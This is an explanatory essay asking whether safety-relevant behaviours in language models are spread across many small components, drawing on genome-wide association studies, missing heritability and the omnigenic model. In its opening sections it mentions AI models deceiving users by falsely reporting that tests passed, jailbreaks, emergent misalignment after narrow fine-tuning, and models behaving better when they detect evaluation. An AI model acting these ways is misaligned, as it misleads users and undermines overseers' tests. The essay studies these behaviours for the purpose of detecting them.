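# Are Safety-Relevant Behaviors in Language Models Spread Across Many Small Components? Lessons from Genetics

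## The question, and the terms it needs from genetics and interpretability

Large language models are neural networks that developers first train to continue text and then train further to act as assistants. Their behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts a little at a time, not from rules that someone wrote down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those weights compute, and much of the interest in the field comes from worries about safety.

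A model that writes software might sometimes deceive its users by reporting that its code passed tests the model never ran. Its developers would want to know whether these false reports come from one part of the network, which they could find, inspect and remove, or from thousands of small contributions throughout it, most of which also do useful work. An inspector who knew where to look could check a single part before release, but if the tendency is spread out, finding nothing wrong in any one place would be weak evidence that the model is honest. Amodei (2025), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), which today they can only discover one by one. How realistic that is depends partly on how the behavior is distributed across the network.

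Geneticists faced a similar question when they looked for a single gene for height or depression. They found thousands of tiny influences scattered across the genome. The comparison is easy to get wrong because geneticists and interpretability researchers use their basic measurements to answer different questions.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an introduction to the subject, explains that the name comes from the way each layer adds a change to the vector rather than overwriting it.

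Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head working at the word "it" may bring in information about the noun "it" refers to. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It feeds the vector at that position through many simple units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

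Because components only add, the final vector at a position is a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{start}} + \sum_i c_i$$

Here $x_{\text{start}}$ is the token's initial vector and $c_i$ is the contribution of the $i$-th head or MLP. The formula doesn't specify whether one term or a thousand matter for a given behavior, but it lets researchers frame the question quantitatively. Each $c_i$ depends on what earlier components added, so changing one term also changes later ones.

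Researchers often find that a property of the text or of the coming answer corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. If $d$ is a vector of length one that points in the "refuse" direction, the product $d \cdot x$ measures how strongly refusal is present. Since $x$ is a sum, so is this:

$$d \cdot x_{\text{final}} = d \cdot x_{\text{start}} + \sum_i d \cdot c_i$$

Many components can therefore contribute to a single direction. Finding a "refuse" direction shows that the behavior is simple at the point where later layers use it, but doesn't show which components produce that direction. Most of them may contribute.

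A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for one concept. *Interpretability through two lenses* gives "ducks" and "words ending in -ing" as examples, and describes a circuit as a network of features that seems to carry out a recognizable piece of reasoning. Most neurons seem to do many unrelated jobs instead of holding one feature each, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* notes. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network holds more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes some interference between features.

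To pull the features apart again, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$ and rewrites each activation as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset and nearly all the strengths $h_j$ are zero for any given input. Each $d_j$ is a candidate feature, and only a candidate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns that an accurate reconstruction does not by itself establish an explanation, and asks for causal tests as well.

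A component can be an attention head, an MLP, a neuron, a single weight or a learned feature. The choice affects how spread out a behavior looks. One SAE feature may draw on hundreds of neurons, so the same behavior could look concentrated if we count features and spread out if we count neurons.

### Removing and swapping parts

Ablation means removing or neutralizing a component to see what changes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) set each attention head's contribution to zero, one at a time, and compared the ablated model with the intact one. The paper likens this to a knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does.

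Even removal is ambiguous. A head affects both which positions later heads attend to and what information they pass on. A "full" ablation removes both effects. The induction-heads researchers mainly used a version that preserves the first and removes the second. Other researchers replace a head's output with its average over many inputs rather than with zero, because the network may never normally receive a zero there. These choices can give different results for the same head. Researchers can also ablate a direction by replacing $x$ with $x - (d \cdot x)\,d$, which removes the property from the stream regardless of which components put it there.

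Activation patching swaps parts between runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the version most people use: overwrite some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and watch the output. *PatchLens* (2026) has a simple example:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
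2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one.

If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays at "Rome", *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. But the information may have been both in that activation and in several other places, and what remained in those places may have been enough to keep the answer at "Rome".

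Ablation mainly tests whether a component is necessary, while this kind of patching mainly tests whether it is sufficient. Patching also needs a well-matched pair of prompts. Such pairs are easy to write for landmarks but much harder for deception, where the prompts must differ in whether the model deceives and in almost nothing else. A poorly matched pair will identify components that track the topic or the tone.

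### Variants, effect sizes and heritability

The human genome is about three billion letters of DNA long, and any two people share nearly all of it. A variant is a place where people differ, usually by one letter. Since everyone has two copies of most chromosomes, a person usually carries zero, one or two copies of a variant's rarer letter.

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) measures a trait in a large number of people and tests each of millions of variants for correlation with it. The effect size of a variant is the average difference in the trait that goes with one extra copy. If people with one copy are on average half a millimeter taller than people with none, the effect size is half a millimeter. Geneticists usually start from a model in which these effects add up:

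$$y = \mu + \sum_j \beta_j g_j + e$$

Here $y$ is a person's height, $\mu$ the average, $g_j$ the number of copies of variant $j$, $\beta_j$ its effect size, and $e$ everything else. The equation looks a lot like the sum over components in a transformer, which is a large part of why the comparison is appealing.

But a GWAS finds correlations. People inherit neighboring variants together, so a signal usually marks a stretch of DNA without showing which letter in it is responsible. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) reports that even when geneticists have identified the letter, they know the biological mechanism for only a small fraction of the effects. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can change any component and rerun the model as often as they want.

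Heritability is the term that causes most trouble. It is the share of the differences in a trait, within some population, that is due to genetic differences:

$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variance due to genes}}{\text{total variance of the trait}}$$

A heritability of 0.8 for height means that 80% of the variance in height within a population is associated with genetic differences, not that genes make 80% of any one person's height. Genes build the human hand, yet the heritability of the number of fingers is low, because most people with fewer than ten lost the others in accidents. Heritability also depends on the population measured. If everyone in it got the same diet, the heritability of height would rise without any change in anyone's DNA.

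In *The Genomic Code* (2024), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney distinguish the question of how a genome specifies a cat rather than a dog from the question of how differences between genomes produce differences within a species. The finding that most traits have very many small causes concerns the second question.

A trained language model is like one individual, and ablating an attention head is like knocking out a gene, because it tests whether this particular network depends on that head. A GWAS instead shows which existing differences between individuals go with differences in the trait. The two methods can give completely different results, since a gene that is identical in every human contributes nothing to heritability, even though knocking it out may be fatal. So finding one indispensable attention head for refusal would not refute the idea that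 refusal is "polygenic" (influenced by many genes, each with a small effect), and the fact that height is polygenic does not predict what ablation will find. A proper counterpart to heritability needs a population, for example many models from different training runs. A substitute that takes less compute is to run one model on many prompts, where both the contributions $c_i$ and the behavior vary.

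### The behaviors in question

Five behaviors matter most for safety here. The simplest is refusal, which means declining a harmful request, such as one for help with a chemical weapon. Developers deliberately train models to refuse, and anyone can see whether a model did, so refusal is relatively easy to study.

Deception is harder, because an experimenter needs some evidence of the model's internal information. To count as deception, the output has to lead someone to believe something that this information contradicts. Giving a false answer is a separate behavior, since a model that names the wrong capital may lack the correct information.

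Broad misalignment after narrow training is often called emergent misalignment. Eric Ho, head of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the best-known case in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Researchers fine-tuned a model only on insecure code, and it then praised dictators and talked of enslaving humanity. This resembles pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, except that these effects came from a round of training and not from a single component.

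The last of the five is awareness of being tested. A model that detects signs of an evaluation may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which casts doubt on tests of the other four. We have no particular reason to expect all five to have the same layout inside the network.

### Who has made the comparison before

The broadest use of the genetic finding is outside AI, in *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex. The post treats the "omnigenic" model, in which nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue affects a trait, as a picture of causation in general. Alexander suggested that fields that make slow progress may be ones where a huge number of small causes are at work, and that their researchers should stop looking for "the" cause of depression or crime and build models that combine many. He was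 fairly hopeful, since genetics had become workable once people accepted that they would have to measure everything. Each letter of DNA is at least a clean, discrete thing to measure, as is each of a language model's weights.

A reply on the forum LessWrong argued for nearly the opposite picture, in which most problems in life come almost entirely from one cause. Its example was a slow computer program. Suppose a step that should take a microsecond takes a millisecond. If the program runs the step once, nobody notices. If it runs the step for each of 10,000 data points, the delay is ten seconds, and if it runs the step for every pair of those points, the delay is more than a day. One loop then accounts for almost all of the running time, so the programmer should find that loop and ignore the rest.

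The disagreement seems to depend on whether causes add or multiply. A few causes can dominate when their effects multiply, but not when many small effects add up. We can't resolve this from the architecture alone, because transformers do both. Their components add to the residual stream, but attention heads multiply what they copy by attention weights, and MLPs are nonlinear.

Alexander allowed for an exception that matters for safety. Multiple sclerosis may explain less than 1% of the variance in depression across a population, yet be almost the whole cause in a few patients. Developers with one deceptive model are in the position of a doctor with one such patient, and the average pattern of many small causes may be a poor guide for them.

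Daniel Tan's *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024) compares using mechanistic interpretability for safety to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. Tan wrote that this approach is powerful when it works, but that some diseases resist treatment anyway, and that doctors practiced inoculation long before they had a germ theory. He preferred to study models mainly through experiments on their behavior. His point was about the effort that understanding takes, and he did not claim that behaviors have thousands of small causes. He also reported that he had looked for refusal circuits in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and largely found nothing interesting. This result is weak evidence because, by his own account, the SAEs he used came from the base model, the version before assistant training, and such SAEs turned out not to capture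 the refusal direction at all.

An earlier post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, came closer to the question. It argued that there may be no shortcut for predicting the behavior of large networks, as with ecosystems, and that the only way to learn what a model does may be to run it. In the discussion that followed, the post's author guessed that detecting deceptive intent from a network's internals is "at least as fine-grained as behavioral genetics or neuroscience", fields where prediction from internal data is still mostly unsolved. A commenter offered a counterexample, which he called unrealistically optimistic, in which researchers find a computation that checks whether the model is still in a training sandbox, change its output, and see the model's behavior change completely. Neither the author nor the commenter had an experiment to support their view.

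Other writers have matched specific concepts from genetics to parts of neural networks. Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) pairs pleiotropy with neurons that do several unrelated things, and elsewhere treats features as the genes of a network, though Olah labels the whole list speculative. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, raises a similar doubt without drawing on genetics. It describes AI models as complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections and recommends studying patterns across many neurons.

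The most developed version of this comparison comes from biology. Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the compressed code inside a network that generates images. They use the comparison to explain how breeders can change one trait and leave the others alone if every trait depends on thousands of variants and most variants affect several traits. They propose that combinations of variants can form separate directions even when single variants do not, much as some face-generating networks let a user change age or glasses independently. However, they are explaining organisms and do not discuss refusal or deception. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* applies the statistics of genetics to a network, but that network has two layers and was trained on simulated genetic data.

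Nobody seems to have fully worked out the comparison with genetics for the safety-relevant behaviors of language models. Most of the specific parallels below therefore have no earlier source, and they are only as good as the experiments on models that support them.

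## What genome-wide studies found: many small effects and missing heritability

Geneticists proposed that many genes of small effect could together shape a trait decades before they could identify any of those genes. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) begins with a dispute from the early 1900s between Mendel's followers and the biometricians. Mendel's followers studied traits that come in distinct types, like those of his peas, and explained them by single genes. The biometricians measured traits that vary smoothly, such as height, and doubted that discrete genes could produce such variation.

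The statistician R. A. Fisher largely settled the matter in 1918. If many genes affect a trait and each person inherits a random selection of their versions, the effects add up to a bell curve, just as the number of heads in a thousand coin tosses does. The more genes there are, the less each one can do. Suppose that $n$ variants affect height, that both versions of each are equally common, and that each copy of the "tall" version adds $a$. Each variant then adds $a^2/2$ to the variance, so the total genetic variance $V$ and the effect $a$ are

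$$V = \frac{n a^2}{2}, \qquad a = \sqrt{\frac{2V}{n}}$$

If the genetic part of height has a standard deviation of 6 cm, ten variants would need effects of about 2.7 cm each to produce that spread, while 10,000 would need effects of less than a millimeter.

The number of genes behind a trait couldn't be read from its bell curve, since a few dozen genes already produce something very close to one. Plant and animal breeders used Fisher's model successfully without knowing how many genes were involved. According to Boyle and colleagues, human geneticists expected each complex trait to depend on a handful of genes with moderately strong effects. In 1999 Risch and colleagues analyzed siblings with autism, found no strong signals, and concluded that there had to be many loci (places in the genome that affect the trait), perhaps 15 or more, which was a strikingly high number at the time.

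### Candidate genes

Researchers who expect fifteen genes to influence a trait can hope to guess some of them. A candidate-gene study starts from a guess about biology. For example, many researchers suspected that serotonin plays a part in depression, so they checked whether one version of *SLC6A4*, a serotonin transporter gene, was more common in people with depression than in people without it.

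By 2013, according to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes in this way, and few groups agreed. Pooled results existed for 26 genes, and seven of these passed the conventional significance threshold, including *SLC6A4*. But the estimated effects were small, and many samples were far too small to detect them. For one serotonin-receptor gene, seven studies combined had about a 6% chance of detecting the effect.

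Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues then ran a far larger test in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). They took the 18 genes studied at least ten times for depression, fixed their analyses in advance, and used samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They tried several definitions of depression, from lifetime diagnosis to current severity, and checked whether a gene mattered only in combination with hardship, such as childhood abuse. They found no clear evidence for any of the 18, alone or combined with hardship, and as a group these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. As Keller stressed in CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019), depression is still heritable, but through a great many variants with minuscule effects.

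Hundreds of papers could go wrong together because a small study of a tiny effect reaches statistical significance only if chance exaggerates the effect. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, also cites flexible analysis as a cause, since researchers with several outcomes to choose from had several chances to find a significant result. An interpretability researcher who picks a few attention heads because their role sounds plausible, and tests them on a few dozen prompts, runs the same risk.

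### How a genome-wide study works

With genome-wide association studies, which took off around 2006, geneticists gave up guessing and tested variants across the whole genome. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies with nearly 5.4 million participants. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Read each person's DNA at a fixed set of places. Yengo and colleagues used 1,385,132 variants. They didn't need every letter, because variants that people inherit together can stand in for one another.
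2. Allow for ancestry. If people in one region are taller because they eat better, any variant that happens to be common there will correlate with height. Geneticists therefore summarize each person's ancestry in a few numbers and include these in the analysis. Yengo and colleagues also analyzed five ancestry groups separately before combining them.
3. Test each variant on its own, by fitting $y = \mu + \beta_j g_j + (\text{age, sex, ancestry}) + e$. This gives an estimated effect $\beta_j$ and a p-value, the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the variant had no association with height.
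4. Apply a strict threshold. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, 1.4 million tests would produce about 70,000 hits by chance alone. Because neighbors are correlated, common variants amount to roughly a million independent tests. Geneticists divide 0.05 by a million and accept only p-values below $5 \times 10^{-8}$.
5. Separate the neighbors. A single causal variant makes many variants around it look significant, so geneticists test which signals remain once they have accounted for the others nearby.
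6. Check the results in new people. Yengo and colleagues used 49,160 Estonians. That was too few to confirm most hits one by one, so they compared the effect sizes as a whole and found a correlation of 0.93 with the original estimates.

Researchers test variants one at a time mainly because it is easier to compute. In *Joint modeling of whole-genome sequencing data for human height*, Depope, Bajzik and colleagues (2026) fitted almost 17 million variants at once to the heights of about 426,000 people. They identified 59 rare variants and gene-level scores, but the regions they found were broadly the ones already known. Testing variants one at a time therefore seems to have found the right regions for height.

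### Height

Height is the best-studied trait in the field because it is easy to measure and highly heritable. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the first three studies, which together included more than 50,000 people, found 54 loci that explained only about 5% of the variation in height. By 2014, geneticists had found 697 loci that together explained 16%. *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* reports that a later study of over 700,000 people brought the count to about 3,290 variants and the share of variation explained to 24%.

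Boyle and colleagues looked below the significance threshold in the 2014 data. They fitted a statistical model in which some variants have exactly zero effect, and estimated that 62% of all common variants have some association with height. Many of these are associated with height only because they sit near a causal variant. After allowing for this, under simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimated that about 3.8% of variants are causal, and that more than 100,000 variants have independent effects on height. The median variant in the genome was associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm, compared with 1.43 mm for the median significant variant.

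Effects that small could easily be noise, so the researchers checked whether each variant's estimated effect (taller or shorter) had the same direction in an independent sample. Even variants with p-values around 0.5, which nobody would report individually, tended to affect height in the same direction in both samples. If the weak signals were noise, the effects in the second sample would have averaged out to zero when compared this way. This is good evidence that the variants as a group affect height, though it can't establish that any particular one does.

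Detecting a variant requires a sample size proportional to the inverse square of its effect, so a variant with a tenth of the effect needs about a hundred times as many people. This is why researchers kept finding more variants as studies grew. Many tiny effects can add up to a large one. Boyle and colleagues calculate that if 100,000 variants each add 0.15 mm, and the "tall" version of each becomes more common by half a percentage point, average height rises by 15 cm.

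In a study of 5.4 million people, Yengo and colleagues found 12,111 independent variants associated with height. These explained about 40% of the variance among people of European ancestry, but only around 10–20% in other groups. Most of the drop between Europeans and Africans seems to come from differences in allele frequencies and in correlations between neighboring variants, not from differences in biology.

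The hits fell into 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, common variants inside those segments accounted for essentially all the heritability that common variants could explain. As a control, the researchers marked out segments in the same way around random variants with similar properties. Those segments accounted for about 27% of that heritability.

This is less extreme than what Boyle and colleagues described. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a variant can have a real effect but add too little variance to detect. Still, for height, the larger study favors effects in thousands of places over effects nearly everywhere. Traits also differ, and for schizophrenia Boyle and colleagues cite an estimate that between 71% and 100% of the genome's million-letter stretches contribute.

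A trait can be spread over thousands of places in the genome and still have a structure that people can understand. Yengo and colleagues compared the hits with 462 genes in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth, and found that dense clusters of hits tended to lie near these genes. The densest cluster, with 25 independent signals, surrounds *ACAN*, a gene that doctors know from patients with short stature and skeletal abnormalities. Studies of about 250,000 people revealed the broad biological pathways long before geneticists had found most of the variants.

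### Missing heritability

Early genome-wide studies accounted for only a small part of the heritability of complex traits. *Ubiquitous Polygenicity of Human Complex Traits* reports that the 180 loci then known for height explained about 10% of the variance, while family studies put heritability at about 80%. For body mass index, 32 loci explained about 1.5% of the variance, against a heritability of 40–60%. Geneticists called the difference "missing heritability". *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* lists proposed explanations, including common variants with effects too small to detect, rare variants that the standard tests did not measure, rearrangements of longer stretches of DNA, interactions among genes or between genes and environment, and overestimates of heritability in the family studies.

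The main answer came from a method that doesn't need to identify any variant. Take many pairs of unrelated people. By chance, some pairs are genetically a little more alike than others. If genes affect height, those pairs should also be a little more alike in height. For a trait on a standardized scale, with $A_{ij}$ as the genetic similarity of persons $i$ and $j$ across all measured variants,

$$\mathbb{E}[y_i y_j] = h^2_{\text{SNP}} \, A_{ij}$$

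The slope $h^2_{\text{SNP}}$ is the share of variance that all these variants explain together, including those that would not pass the significance threshold. Using methods like this, geneticists found that most of the missing heritability came from variants that had not passed the threshold. Estimates of the amount differ. Boyle and colleagues cite 86% of the expected heritability for height, while the 40–50% of total variance that Yengo and colleagues give for common variants implies a smaller share. An analogous calculation for a language model would estimate how much all its attention heads together contribute to differences in refusal between prompts, without first finding the important ones.

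Geneticists next suspected that rare variants might account for the missing heritability, but to test this they needed complete genome sequences from a very large number of people. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used sequences from 347,630 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Their study, published online in *Nature* in November 2025, covers 34 traits and about 40 million variants, including some found in only one in 10,000 copies of the genome. The researchers compared the heritability they estimated from the sequences with a family-based estimate from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database.

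On average, the sequences accounted for about 88% of the family-based heritability estimate, with 68 percentage points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. For 15 traits, the two estimates did not differ significantly. For height, the sequence-based estimate was still lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.88 from families. For the length of telomeres (the caps at the ends of chromosomes), the sequences accounted for only about a third of the family-based estimate. The rare-variant share may be somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only traits with a detectable contribution from rare variants.

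Estimating total heritability is much easier than finding the variants responsible for it. Wainschtein and colleagues also searched for individual variants, using a significance threshold ten times stricter than usual because sequencing covers many more variants. They found 12,129 associations, but on average these explained only 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of the heritability from rare ones.

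### Two readings of the 88%

Twin studies give higher figures than either side of that comparison. They rely on identical twins sharing all their DNA and fraternal twins about half of the DNA that varies. In the simplest version, heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations:

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

The formula assumes that identical twins' environments are no more similar than those of fraternal twins. Twin studies typically estimate heritability at 50–60%, whereas the family-based estimates of Wainschtein and colleagues average only about a third, so 88% of the family-based figure is a heritability of only about 30%.

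In The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev concludes that twin studies overestimate heritability by a factor of about two. He points to three methods that have different weaknesses but each give an average heritability of about 30%. One compares people after accounting for their parents' DNA, another uses chance differences in how much DNA siblings share, and the third is the sequencing study. Gusev also notes that hundreds of millions of even rarer variants added almost nothing in an exploratory analysis, which suggests that they explain little of the missing heritability.

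Scott Alexander is less convinced. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, he describes both camps claiming victory from the same graph. Those who think traits are highly heritable point out that geneticists have now found nearly all the heritability they were looking for. Their opponents reply that there was never much to find. Alexander mainly objects that the second view explains too little. Critics of twin studies often blame people's tendency to marry others like themselves, or genetic differences between social and regional groups. These might distort estimates for education, but the new figures for blood-cell counts are just as far below the twin estimates, and people don't choose spouses by their blood-cell counts. UK Biobank also measured intelligence with a short, unreliable test, and a standard correction would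 raise the heritability estimate to about 55%.

Gusev's case is strong because the three methods agree, but they agree on averages over different sets of traits. For body mass index, his own worked example, the sibling method gives 39–55% and the other two give only 29–34%, so "mostly answered" may be premature. This disagreement is about how much of the variation is genetic. Neither writer suggests that a few strong common variants explain the gap, so the finding of many small effects holds on both readings. Similarly, if an interpretability researcher reports that some set of components accounts for 88% of a behavior, the figure means little until we know what total it is a share of.

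### Why the effects are small

Part of the reason is that so many genes can affect a trait. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* describes a long list of variants even for relatively simple traits, such as the level of urate in the blood. The long list for a disease such as diabetes therefore can't be explained only by the disease involving several processes, each with its own genes. Boyle and colleagues attribute the pattern to the dense connections among genes in a cell, through which a change in almost any active gene can affect the few that act on the trait directly.

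The other part is natural selection. The variance that a variant explains depends on its frequency $p$ as well as its effect $\beta$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 2p(1-p)\beta^2$$

A mutation that changes height by 30 mm but is present in only one in 10,000 copies of a stretch of DNA adds about 0.18 mm² to the variance in height. A variant that changes height by 1 mm, with both versions equally common, adds 0.5 mm², almost three times as much. If large effects tend to be harmful, people who carry the variants that cause them leave fewer descendants, so those variants stay rare. That leaves many common variants whose effects are too small for selection to remove them.

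O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*, call this "flattening". To test for it they needed a measure of how evenly heritability is spread. Counting every variant with a nonzero effect won't do, since the count depends heavily on how small an effect the study can detect. They used an effective number of variants instead:

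$$M_e = \frac{3M}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\beta^4]}{\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]^2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of variants and $\beta$ is a variant's effect on a standardized scale, where $\beta^2$ is the heritability it explains. The fourth power gives large effects much more weight, so a few strong variants lower $M_e$. In the researchers' example, 100 variants affect a trait, but four of them each explain a sixth of the heritability, so the effective number is only about nine. For common variants, the researchers estimate an effective number of roughly 10 for red hair, 3,600 for height and 14,000 for schizophrenia.

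Selection has had the most influence on which variants became common, so if flattening is real, heritability should be more evenly spread among common variants than among less common ones. O'Connor and colleagues could make the comparison for 15 traits, and found about a fourfold difference. They expect a much larger difference between common variants and new mutations, on which selection has not yet acted. Genome-wide studies of this kind can't measure new mutations, so this expectation depends on their evolutionary simulations, in which the difference was at least thirtyfold. The cause of the selection is also uncertain. *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation* (Koch and Sunyaev, 2021) reviews evidence that selection is stronger against variants with larger effects, but that it acts partly through other traits. For example, a variant that affects height may be rare because it also reduces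 fertility.

Flattening weakens the simplest argument from genetics to language models. Training a single network has no equivalent of a population in which carriers of harmful variants die out, so an ablation is more like a new mutation than a common variant. If O'Connor and colleagues are right that new mutations have far more uneven effects than common variants do, removing a few components could matter a great deal even if ordinary variation in behavior comes from thousands.

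### Single-gene diseases and rare variants with large effects

Some conditions have one main cause. Cystic fibrosis, for example, results from damage to both copies of a single gene. Boyle and colleagues note that single-gene diseases mostly come from changes to proteins, while the variants behind complex traits mostly lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes and presumably adjust how active those genes are. In a language model, the nearest equivalent of the first kind of change might be disabling a component, and the nearest equivalent of the second might be slightly changing how strongly a component responds.

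Even where one gene dominates, thousands of others may have some influence. O'Connor and colleagues consider a severe developmental disorder of the brain that usually comes from a mutation in one or a few genes. Common variants also affect it slightly, so a count of nonzero effects might reach 10,000, about as many as for a highly polygenic disease. The effective number, which takes the sizes of the effects into account, would be about ten. A long list of contributing components in a language model would be just as uninformative without the sizes of their effects.

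Both common variants and rare mutations contribute to schizophrenia. The common variants are scattered so widely that geneticists with 108 significant loci found no category of genes that stood out overall, although some loci were near plausible genes. Studies of rare and new mutations gave a much clearer result. Boyle and colleagues summarize them as showing that these mutations occur more often than expected by chance in genes for the connections between neurons, including a group of proteins around one called ARC, and in genes for receptors and calcium channels that neurons use for signaling. Such mutations are easier to interpret because they have large effects and seem to act more directly on the disease. They explain little of the variation in the population because few people carry them, but they may be the most important factor in a carrier's risk.

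Rare and common variants often lie close together. Of the rare variants that Wainschtein and colleagues linked to height, 97% were within 100,000 letters of a locus that earlier studies had found. A single strong effect can therefore help geneticists choose which of the many weak signals nearby to pursue.

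## How distant parts come to influence a trait: the omnigenic model and its counterpart in transformers

Most variants that affect a disease lie near genes with no obvious connection to it. Boyle and colleagues grouped genes by function and estimated how much each group contributed to the heritability of schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. Genes with a plausible role, such as immune-response genes in Crohn's disease, contributed somewhat more than their share. But a group's contribution depended mostly on how many genes it contained. For all three diseases, the largest group, genes for proteins that bind to other proteins, contributed the most.

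It mattered whether the DNA was active in the right tissue. Variants in DNA that is active in the nervous system contributed to schizophrenia, while variants in DNA that is inactive there contributed little or nothing. It made little difference whether the DNA active in the nervous system was also active in other organs. So we need to explain how almost any gene that a cell uses, including one for routine maintenance, can affect a trait.

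### The omnigenic model

Boyle and colleagues proposed that a modest number of "core" genes act on a trait directly. Every other gene active in the relevant tissue is "peripheral" and affects the trait only by way of core genes. A typical influence works like this:

1. A person carries a variant that regulates a nearby gene, so their cells make slightly more or less of that gene's product.
2. The product affects other genes and proteins. It may switch genes on or off, modify a protein or pass on a signal.
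3. After a few such steps the change reaches one or more core genes and shifts their activity slightly.
4. The trait shifts slightly as a result.

The third step depends on the shape of the network. In many real networks, a few long-range links put any two points within a few steps of each other, which network theorists call the "small world" property. Boyle and colleagues assumed that the networks inside cells have it, but at the time nobody had mapped the weaker regulatory effects well enough to check.

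Peripheral genes can together contribute more to heritability than core genes because there are so many of them, perhaps 100 or more for every core gene. Suppose a typical peripheral gene has a fifth of the effect of a typical core gene. Variance is proportional to the square of the effect, so each peripheral gene adds a twenty-fifth as much variance as a core gene. A hundred of them add four times as much as the one core gene. Most of the heritability would then come from genes that are little help in understanding how the trait works.

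The model also predicts a great deal of pleiotropy. A gene a few steps from the core genes of one trait is probably also a few steps from the core genes of any other trait that depends on the same tissue. Boyle and colleagues call this "network pleiotropy", in which a variant affects two traits because both depend on the same network, not because one trait causes the other.

### When indirect effects carry most of the heritability

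Liu, Li and Pritchard (2018), in *Trans effects on gene expression can drive omnigenic inheritance*, put the model into equations. They count a gene as core only if its product affects the trait by some route other than regulating other genes. For person $i$, the trait is

$$Y_i = \bar{Y} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \gamma_j \,(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the activity of core gene $j$, $\gamma_j$ is its direct effect on the trait, $M$ is the number of core genes, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. Peripheral genes are missing from the sum because their direct effect is zero. They can matter only by changing some $x_{ij}$.

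A genetic variant acts in *cis* if it regulates a gene close to it on the chromosome, and in *trans* if it affects a gene elsewhere in the genome, presumably through other genes. Liu and colleagues gathered estimates from humans, mice, flies and yeast. In most of them, trans effects account for between 60% and 90% of the genetic variance in a typical gene's activity, and Liu and colleagues use 70% as a round figure. Individual trans effects are so weak that only a handful reached significance in blood samples from 913 people, so a typical gene must have a very large number of them.

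The genetic variance of the trait then has three parts:

$$V_G = \sum_j \gamma_j^2 \sigma^2_{j,\text{cis}} + \sum_j \gamma_j^2 \sigma^2_{j,\text{trans}} + \sum_{j \neq k} \gamma_j \gamma_k\, C(j,k)$$

The first two are the cis and trans variances of each core gene's activity. In the third, $C(j,k)$ is the genetic covariance between core genes $j$ and $k$, which measures how much variants change the activity of both genes together. Core genes are rarely neighbors on a chromosome, so this part comes almost entirely from trans effects.

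If the covariances average out to zero, the trait has the same split as its core genes, about 30% cis and 70% trans. But the covariance part can become much larger than the other two, because there are $M^2 - M$ ordered pairs of core genes and only $M$ core genes. For example, if there are 100 equally important core genes and the average correlation between them is just 0.05, counted as positive when two genes move the trait in the same direction, the covariances add almost five times as much variance as the other two parts combined. The trans share then rises from 70% to about 95%.

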